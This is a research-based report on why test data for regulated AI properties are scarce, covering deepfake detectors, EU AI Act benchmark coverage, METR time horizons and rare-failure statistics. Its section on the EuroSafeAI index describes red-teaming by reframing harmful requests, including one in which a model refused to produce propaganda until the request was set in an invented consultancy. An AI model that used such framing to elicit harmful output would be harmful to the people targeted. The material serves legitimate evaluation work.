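# Data scarcity as a limit on testing AI systems for properties that regulators care about

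## What test data must contain

Lawmakers, standards bodies and auditors want evidence that an AI system does not discriminate, deceive people, leak private data or help someone cause harm on a large scale. A trait that a law, standard or audit covers is a governance-relevant property. The usual way to check for one is to run the system on prepared cases whose correct answers the tester knows, and count its errors. For many of these properties, even a well-run test cannot settle the question, because the cases are missing or too few, their owners cannot share them, or nobody can vouch for the answers.

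### Who tests, and under which rules

The company that builds an AI system does much of the testing, because it has the model, the engineers and usually the data. Outside auditors also test systems, either for the developer or for customers who do not trust the developer's numbers, as do regulators and government institutes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common argument for outside testing, that developers should not assess their own systems. *Data-Centric Governance* (McGregor and Hostetler, 2023), a paper on turning governance rules into datasets, advises a similar separation within companies between the people who verify a system and the people who build it, since a merged team tends to bend the requirements towards what the system can already do.

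Testers look for different properties in different systems. In a program that ranks job applicants, they look mostly for bias and inaccuracy. For the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, Reuel and colleagues point to capabilities such as deception and long-range planning, which could enable misuse or make a model hard to control.

The main legal example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Developers of high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027 if the system serves a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 if it is a safety component in a regulated product. Developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must evaluate them by standardised protocols, including adversarial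 testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The rules for these models have applied since August 2025 and have been enforced since August 2026. Legislators postponed the high-risk dates partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. For now, developers of those models can use a code of practice instead.

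### When data express a property

Evaluation data are the labelled cases on which a tester runs a system. A case may be a job application, a question to a chatbot or a ten-second video. The label records the correct answer, and the correct answers used to score a system are called the ground truth. The AI Act has a narrower term, "testing data". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it reaches the market. Confirming expected performance is easier than answering most governance questions, because those are usually about behaviour that nobody expected or wanted.

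A collection of evaluation data can be enormous and still useless for a given property. Data express a property when three conditions hold:

- The property would show in the cases. On at least some of them, a system that had it would behave differently from a system that did not.
- The labels are right, so that a tester can read the difference off.
- The cases resemble real use closely enough for the result to carry over.

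Test data can be real and accurate and still fail to reveal a property. McGregor and Hostetler recount how the navigation app Waze sent drivers in Los Angeles towards unusually quiet roads, which were quiet because the area was on fire. The app would have passed a test on accurate records of a month of ordinary commutes, because empty roads are good routes on ordinary days. Reuel and colleagues describe the same problem with general-purpose models. If a model never misbehaves during a test, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Such tests therefore give only a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

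Labels can be unreliable even when the cases are genuine. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected video, audio and images that people had flagged during 2024 as possible deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that pass for real. The labellers could not tell whether some of the audio was fake, because a skilled human impersonator and a cloned voice can sound alike. When no source could confirm whether a clip was real, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. (A detector is any method that judges whether an output or a model shows a property, in this case whether a recording is AI-made.) Although the recordings are the right ones to test on, a new detector with the same blind spots as the old ones will look better on these clips than it is. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge the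 correlation between the labels and the detectors as a limitation.

Disagreement between labellers is a fairly small problem here. When the leader of the labelling team rechecked a tenth of the collection, 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels differed, mostly because one of the two people had chosen "unknown". In about 2% of cases or fewer, one person chose "real" and the other chose "fake".

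Test data must resemble real use. For example, users who want to get past a filter that scores online comments for toxicity misspell their insults. A test set of correctly spelled insults would show whether the filter recognises plain abuse, and few people would dispute the labels, but it would not show whether the filter catches the misspelled versions. In examples that McGregor and Hostetler reproduce, a sentence calling someone an "idiot" scored 84% for toxicity, and the same sentence with "idiiot" scored 20%.

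The AI Act's requirements for test data come close to these conditions. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data for high-risk systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", and must take account of the setting in which people will use the system. A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* extends the requirement to the labels. The article does less to ensure that the data would reveal a property. Developers must state what they assume the data measure and identify gaps that prevent compliance, but a representative sample of ordinary use with error-free labels could satisfy most of the article and contain none of the rare cases that matter. Tests for bias often lack information about people's ethnicity or health, which the new Article 4a lets developers process under strict conditions.

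Which condition is in doubt usually depends on where the test cases come from. Deployment data, the records of a system's inputs, outputs and effects in real use, are realistic by nature, but a new system has none. McGregor and Hostetler call this problem the data paradox. Synthetic data are artificial cases, often generated by another AI model. Their maker can include any rare event they think of and often knows the labels in advance, but the cases may not resemble anything a real user would send. When testers cannot observe a property, they sometimes use a measurable proxy, such as surname and address for ethnicity, and the labels are then only as accurate as the proxy.

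### Construct validity, training data and access

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. It depends on how that property is defined as well as on the data. Reuel and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a well-known exam for language models. Its makers present it as a test of understanding and knowledge, but it records how often a model answers questions correctly, and nobody has shown how closely the two are related.

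Fairness tests run into the same problem. In one of McGregor and Hostetler's invented case histories, a firm defines fairness as statistically equal error rates across demographic groups and builds a dataset to match. Even if the dataset included every group and labeled every example correctly, it would not show whether equal error rates are what a discrimination statute requires. Someone would still have to justify the definition, however much data the firm collected.

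Reuel and colleagues also distinguish ecological validity and internal validity. Ecological validity is whether results carry over to settings outside the test, which is close to resemblance to real use. Internal validity is whether a result reflects the model or merely the method of testing. One way to check internal validity is to run the test on a "model organism", a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have the property. If the test misses the property there, its results on other models are weak evidence.

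A shortage of test data also differs from the better-known shortage of training data. Developers short of training data need text or images in bulk, and synthetic material may serve. Testers need particular cases, sometimes only a few hundred, and must keep them all out of the training data. If test cases get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers. McGregor and Hostetler contrast AI tests with car crash tests, which are hard to cheat, and propose independent "evaluation authorities" that would guard the test data.

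Access to the model is a separate obstacle. Reuel and colleagues report that outside researchers and auditors often cannot examine the most advanced systems well enough to test them, because developers are concerned about intellectual property, privacy, legal uncertainty and safety. A regulator could remove that obstacle by ordering developers to grant access, but the auditor would still need recordings of the accents or examples of the frauds to test on.

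### A voice test with mostly one accent

The tests Amazon provided for devices that listen for the word "Alexa" defined the industry standard for wake-word detectors when McGregor and Hostetler wrote about them in 2023. These detectors are the components that detect whether someone has just addressed the device. Laboratories typically ran the tests with a calibrated artificial head and torso in place of a human speaker. Most of the speakers in the test set had what McGregor and Hostetler call the standard Nebraska accent. The set also included radio programmes, mostly in broadcasters' voices, to check that a device did not activate when nobody had addressed it.

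The labels are sound, since a recording either contains the word or does not. The data may well have been good enough for the test's main question, whether the hardware picks up the word through noise. But the data could not show whether the device worked equally well for everyone, which requires a fair number of speakers with other accents. The radio programmes also didn't sound much like a household, where people mumble, shout and talk over the television.

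McGregor and Hostetler connect these gaps to problems that appeared in use. Wake-word systems often activated in response to unusual sounds and performed worse for Black speakers. One device activated at random, recorded a voice memo and sent it to someone. Many of the systems had biases that nobody discovered until academics evaluated them. McGregor and Hostetler write that "aspects of performance that are not directly measured are unknown". They inferred the link between the test set and the incidents and did not rerun the test with other voices, so it is unclear how many of these problems a broader test set would have caught.

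### The Facebook deepfake contest

In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook (now Meta) launched in 2019, entrants wrote programs to tell altered videos from untouched ones. The challenge comes closer to an experiment because the organisers scored the same programs on two sets of data.

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook built a dataset that was careful by the standards of its time. The company commissioned videos of 3,426 paid actors, filmed indoors and outdoors without professional lighting or make-up. The actors agreed to let software manipulate their faces. Engineers then swapped faces between them by several methods, chiefly the one that most makers of public deepfakes were using, and produced more than 100,000 clips. Because Facebook made the fakes itself, it knew which clips were fake. It also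 added blur, overlays and changes of frame rate to make the clips more like real-world videos.

Entrants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge could test their systems on a public set of 4,000 videos, but a hidden set of 10,000 decided the prizes. The best entry on the public set got about 83% of the videos right. McGregor and Hostetler report that it got about 57% right on the hidden set and fell from first place to 905th. The eventual winner had ranked fourth on the public set with about 82% and scored about 65% on the hidden one. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) adds that the other four prize winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public set, and that none of the 2,114 participants reached 70% on the hidden set.

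For a regulator, the change in ranking is arguably worse than the drop in scores. If every detector had lost twenty points, the public test would still have identified the best one. Instead, a buyer who trusted the public score would have chosen a detector that 904 others beat.

McGregor and Hostetler explain that the entrants had in effect built detectors of swapped faces, which missed many other kinds of manipulation. Later analysis also found that the programs regularly raised false alarms on people with skin conditions such as vitiligo. This is a discrimination problem that the contest's overall accuracy score did not reveal.

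The 57% calls for some caution, because the fall combines several effects and is not an exact measure of the move from staged to real-world videos. McGregor and Hostetler call the hidden set user data, but by Meta's account it mixed genuine and fake clips from the internet with new videos that the company had made for the purpose, and it included extra distortions that the public set lacked. Luck probably played a part too, since 35,109 submitted models competed on the same 4,000 videos and the top one had likely fitted some quirks of that set. Dolhansky and colleagues drew a more hopeful lesson, that a model trained only on the company's videos could generalise to real deepfakes.

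### Deepfake detectors since 2025

Later researchers removed part of that ambiguity by testing on material that was already circulating. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, gathered clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms and ran eight published detectors on them. All eight did worse than on their usual benchmarks, and the accuracy of one, LAA-Net, fell from 99% to 69%.

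In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media, using only items that outside sources had verified. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The best detectors from universities and government reached about 75% on images and 74% on videos. The collection is small, at 232 images and 173 videos, and mostly American. But results were worse on the larger collection that Chandra and colleagues assembled, where AUC for freely available video detectors fell by half from earlier benchmarks, leaving many of them near guessing.

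Two studies help explain why laboratory test sets mislead. Lin and colleagues found that even the untouched images differ, because laboratory sets take their "real" examples from celebrity portraits or crisp high-resolution photographs, whereas real pictures on social media are often small and heavily compressed. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that real and generated videos in clean benchmarks may differ in frame rate or file encoding. Even when the labels are correct, a detector can then score above 97% partly by recognising the encoding instead of signs that a video was generated.

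Liu and colleagues also separated two causes of weaker detection. Changing the video generator and subject matter lowered one detector's AUC from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression. Another detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 after five rounds of the re-encoding that occurs when people repost a video. On the full set of 10,000 videos, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of real footage, none of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes. They simulated the reposting based on real uploads to six platforms, so it too is only an approximation of real use.

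More varied training data and more careful tuning can improve detectors. Yang and colleagues found that detectors generally did well on social-media clips after training on their new, more varied collection. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took one of the weak open models from Chandra and colleagues' study, tuned it more carefully and raised its accuracy by 18 points to 81%, compared with 82% for the best commercial product. Poor tuning therefore explains some of the reported gap. Both figures remain below the 90% that Chandra and colleagues think a detector should reach on their data, given how often their labellers agreed.

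## Which regulated properties have test datasets

Deepfake detection has several public test sets, though detectors tend to score too well on them. Some other properties that the AI Act covers have none. Coverage is the share of the properties named in a rule for which suitable evaluation data exist. Measuring it requires choosing a list of properties, which datasets to search and what counts as suitable. Researchers who made these choices differently have reached quite different estimates of coverage for the same law.

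Some regulated properties have no test dataset. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the EU AI Act's requirements for language models into tests. They found nothing they could use to test corrigibility, which in the Act means how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome of using a system. The term had no clear technical definition, so nobody could have written test cases for it.

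In other cases a dataset exists but measures something else. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to process several media, such as text, images and audio. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI classifier to search popular benchmarks for questions on that ability, and the classifier counted 6,649 in MMLU, the knowledge exam. But those questions are text. A model that cannot process images could still answer, for instance, a geometry problem that describes a diagram in words.

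A dataset can also address the right property but be too poor to use. To test for leaks of personal data, Guldimann and colleagues gave each model some context, such as a person's name, and checked whether it produced a private detail, such as that person's email address. All 12 models got full marks, but the researchers attributed this to the test, which could not detect memorisation in any model. They did not know what most of the models had trained on, so they took their examples from the Pile, a public collection of text. A model could therefore pass even if it had memorised the addresses of people who were not in those examples.

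Better test cases might fix the privacy test. More text questions would not help test image processing, and corrigibility has to be defined before anyone can collect test cases for it.

### COMPL-AI's eighteen requirements

Guldimann and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI went through the whole Act and extracted 18 technical requirements for language models. They linked 12 of them to public benchmarks, including requirements on robustness, resistance to attacks, copyright, privacy, bias, discrimination and toxic content.

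The other six requirements have no benchmarks. Two of them, corrigibility and explainability, have no accepted measure. A language model will produce an explanation of its answer on request, but researchers have no rigorous way to measure how far its outputs can be explained. The developer fills in a form for two more, a general description of the model and its environmental impact. The last two are summaries, one of risks and one of evaluations, which draw on the results of the other tests. So only two of the 18 requirements lack test data that they need, and "12 out of 18" overstates the shortage.

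However, the 12 are a generous count, because three of them did not distinguish between models. Every model got full marks for privacy, but this result is uninformative. Every model also scored zero on traceability, which is a real finding, because none had a built-in watermark (a hidden statistical mark that identifies AI-written text). The researchers could not assess the suitability of the training data because they had no access to it.

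Some of the remaining tests are loose substitutes. Guldimann and colleagues tested interpretability, which the Act describes as a deployer's ability to interpret a system's output, by measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They acknowledge that this misses part of the requirement. They used two tests for discrimination, neither of them much like ranking job applicants. One measures whether a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex, and the other compares the recommendations it gives to people with different protected characteristics.

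The list of requirements also limits what this exercise could find, because none of the 18 concerns a model that evades its overseers. Guldimann and colleagues decided that the Act's principle of human oversight applies to whole systems and their deployment, and therefore imposes no technical requirement on the underlying model. A test suite could therefore cover all 18 requirements without testing for such evasion.

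In autumn 2026, *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) still listed benchmarks for 12 of the 18 requirements. The paper describes a dashboard that the bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models. For explainability and corrigibility, which have no benchmarks, named reviewers score the model against a rubric. Staff attest to the general description and the two summaries on forms. For environmental impact, the dashboard records the electricity used by the evaluation itself, not the energy used to train the model.

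A bank that has to make a decision can sensibly rely on a rubric and a responsible person. However, these do not let an outsider check the decision, and two banks could reasonably score the same model differently.

Even when a requirement has a benchmark, the score may be based on very few responses. In one review at the bank, a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI came from ten responses. When someone asked what the score was based on, staff had to search a 209-line log to find them.

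### Counting 194,955 questions

Prandi and colleagues used a different list, based on the code of practice, of 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). They counted how many questions in well-known benchmarks relate to each.

The study took five benchmarks from the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, leaving out tests of pure coding or mathematics: MMLU, BBQ (social bias), Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning), CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). It also included Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions that the companies' reports did not yet use, to see whether recent tests were any better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU and 30% from BBQ.

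There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used an AI judge. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label the whole corpus.

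A question could receive several labels, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. Prandi and colleagues calculated each property's share within each benchmark and then averaged the six results, so that MMLU would not outweigh the other five.

| Property | Questions | Average share of relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
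| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Processing several media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | under 0.1% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 | under 0.1% |
| Autonomy | 5 | under 0.1% |
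| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Two further properties, collusion between AI systems and conflict between them, also had no questions.

Many of the large question counts overstate what the questions can show. MMLU supplies more than 88,000 of the hallucination questions because the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, but not knowing something is a different problem from making things up. TruthfulQA's 738 questions, written specifically to draw out falsehoods, are probably more useful for testing hallucination than all of MMLU's. About 96% of the bias questions come from BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics and mostly reflects Western ideas of bias. The questions on misalignment with human intentions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy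 exams.

The count for harmful use also looks doubtful. The judge labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and it gave the hallucination label to exactly as many. The judge may well have attached both labels to the same questions more or less automatically. It is hard to see how most exam questions could reveal a tendency to do harm, though Prandi and colleagues present the count as a strength of the newer exam.

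The problem is worse when the properties are grouped into broad risks. The researchers map 88% of the corpus to harmful manipulation, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control. Nearly all of that 88% is questions about hallucination and bias, and only 642 questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception.

The zeros could be mistakes by the judge, which missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. The check on 597 questions also barely tested the judge on rare properties. The judge found only five questions on autonomy in the entire corpus, so the sample probably contained none, and how well it recognises them is unknown. The zeros are still plausible, because a multiple-choice exam is poorly suited to testing whether a model would copy itself to another computer.

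Prandi and colleagues write at one point that the field lacks any standardised method to detect these capabilities. Finding none in six benchmarks does not support that claim, because those benchmarks consist mostly of general-knowledge questions. The paper's own table of tests that developers use includes SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which appear in reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, but the corpus leaves them out. The figure of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities is partly a result of that choice.

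They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but argue that confidential tests do not contribute to public accountability. That is a fair complaint about disclosure. Their count supports the narrower conclusion, still useful to a regulator, that a developer could report excellent results on all six benchmarks while providing almost no evidence about cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

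### Specialised tests in 2026

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index from 19 public safety benchmarks. They selected 1,188 items, sorted them under the code's four main risks (weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and tested 18 models. Their software, data and results are public, so outsiders can rerun or change the whole pipeline. They also cite EU-Agent-Bench, which tests whether AI agents break EU law in generated scenarios.

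So public test data did exist for risks on which Prandi and colleagues had found almost nothing. But some gaps remain. Emmerson and colleagues describe loss of control as deception, power-seeking and misalignment, and do not mention self-replication. They acknowledge that coverage is uneven across the four risks and that a score does not establish legal compliance.

In the index, Emmerson and colleagues also try to make old test cases more revealing. They first run each case as published, but leave the result out of the score because the model may have seen the case in training. They then vary the wording, the level of formality or the framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another AI model places the request in an invented workplace, with instructions, documents and a conversation history. Fixed rules or two AI judges score the responses, and higher scores mean safer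 behaviour.

A rewritten case is useful only if it still tests the same harm. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% did. The figure was 67% for manipulation items, and 50% for those with changed wording or formality. These samples are small, with eight pairs for each combination of risk and type of rewriting, but some of the manipulation score probably measures something different from what the original benchmark measured.

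In one example published by Emmerson and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create an AI that produces propaganda against feminist movements, but complied when the request was set in an invented consultancy. The scenario's instructions also described an assistant that works "without external compliance or ethical constraints", although the researchers had told the model that wrote the scenario to leave out any language about ethics or compliance. Either the realistic setting or that wording may have changed Llama's behaviour.

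The dashboard lets users switch from a model's average score to its worst-case score, which uses the lowest score for each item across all the variations. Scores fall by between 14 and 37 points, partly because the lowest of several uneven results is always below their average. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 73, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, fell from 72 to 36. A regulator who cares about rare failures would learn little from the average. But in a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, only ten agreed that they understood what a score does not represent.

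Bench-2-CoP also found no coverage of automated AI research in the benchmarks it examined, but specialised tests exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, measures how well they do long software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its analysis code and raw data are public, so others can check its calculations. However, METR has limited capacity, so it sometimes publishes measurements of new models late or skips a model.

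Some of the best evidence is not public. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. The complaint by Prandi and colleagues about confidential tests applies here, since a good evaluation exists but outsiders cannot check or repeat it.

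### What developers report about social impacts

A public dataset helps a regulator only if someone reports the results. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties. The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

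Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. It got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64.

The way the researchers collected the reports explains some of that difference. They found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so they included a paper on bias because it evaluated bias. They included developers' reports regardless of content and gave them a zero for everything they left out. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues point out. A developer who thoroughly described a poor bias test could score 3.

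Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators. The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. The researchers also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but that trend is less clear because the quarterly average fell to 0.32 in mid-2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the last quarter studied.

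Interviews with ten people at model developers suggest two causes of gaps in evaluation. Reliable methods are scarce for privacy and working conditions. Developers evidently know how to report environmental costs, since such reporting used to be common, but they may lack an incentive. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". New test data would help with privacy but not with environmental costs or working conditions, because the facts about those are in developers' own records.

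### How coverage disappears

A dataset that is good enough one year can be inadequate the next, because models improve. METR's research on long tasks is the clearest case. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR measures or estimates that time for each task, runs the model on all of them, and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

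METR can measure the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if the model fails some tasks. If it completes almost all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate from very little data. The old tasks still set a lower limit on what the model can do, but they no longer provide the upper limit that a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities usually needs.

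In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks.

The improvement did not last long. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that the collection was nearly saturated, meaning that the newest models could complete most of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from a short working day to more than a full working week.

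METR then added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They also added open-ended tasks relevant to AI research, whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

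The open-ended tasks restore some coverage because models still fail at them, but their ground truth is less certain. The usefulness of a proposed evaluation, unlike whether a program passes its checks, is a matter of judgement, in this case by one organisation's employees. Another laboratory could run the same models and reach a different verdict without anyone having made a mistake.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. An increase in a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Fithian could find this because METR had released its data.

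Replacing saturated tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. The post also predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. This forecast may be too pessimistic, but developers release new models every few months, and a new benchmark may be saturated before it is finished.

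## How many cases a test needs

A dataset that suits a property well can still be too small to answer a regulator's question. One failure is enough to prove that a system can fail, but showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes tens of thousands of cases. Comparing how it treats two groups takes enough people from each. Testers can calculate most of these numbers before a test, so they can tell in advance whether it could answer the question.

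### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose a system passes all n of its test cases. Its failure rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. If the system fails on a share p of all cases, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is then the p that solves

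(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system's failure rate is p, the probability that n independent cases produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that if n independent cases produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

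A test of 100 cases with no failures rules out failure rates above 3%, and a test of 1,000 rules out rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. If one case fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, and the tester would need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

The approximation works well above about 30 cases. Below that, the exact formula gives slightly lower limits, but they are still too high to be of much use. Ten cases with no failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The BNP Paribas score of 0.50 also came from ten responses. If five of the ten passed, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

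Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule of three in medicine back to 1975 and describes it as a regulatory requirement in such cases. If none of a trial's 3,000 patients had a side effect, the rule excludes rates above 0.1% overall, but if only 150 of them were over 80, the limit for that age group is 2%. These limits are upper bounds rather than estimates of the actual rate, and the review warns that using them to assign frequencies to side effects can make some look more common than they are.

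Even a low upper limit on a chatbot's failure rate can allow many failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. If a model has no failures on 1,000 test queries, its failure rate could still be just under 0.3%, or almost three million failures per billion queries.

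### What breaks the rule of three

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, and test cases often aren't. Someone who needs 30,000 prompts may write 300 templates and fill each with 100 different names. If the system passes or fails a template regardless of the name, the tester has 300 independent cases rather than 30,000, and the limit is 1% instead of 1 in 10,000.

The cases must also be a random sample of the use that the tester cares about. If a system has no failures on a sample of ordinary questions, the tester can put an upper limit on its failure rate for ordinary questions. The tester learns little about how often it would fail for people who are trying to make it fail, because they don't pick their questions at random and they repeat whatever works. The result also applies only to the version tested, and developers change their models often.

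Finally, the test has to detect the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a study claims a treatment caused no harm, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If an automatic judge catches only half of a chatbot's harmful replies, the limit doubles to 6/n, and the tester needs twice as many cases to bring it back down. If the judge can't detect some kind of harm at all, no number of cases will give a limit for it.

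### Getting more out of each case

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

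Some of that increase could come from errors by the automatic judge that scored the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of the questions, even if every reply were harmless. The 18% for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but a test for very rare failures needs a judge whose mistakes are even rarer than the failures.

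Sampling 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing a reply) to make harmful replies more common. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A reply that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure. The average weight across all samples, with harmless replies counting as zero, estimates the real model's failure rate. With 500 replies they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had sampled repeatedly from the real model.

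Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They periodically shift effort towards half-written replies that seem to be heading for a failure. Both methods use the model's internals, which outside auditors often can't access.

These methods also reduce only the number of replies needed per question, so a test still needs just as many different questions. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one question is a poor guide to the probability for another.

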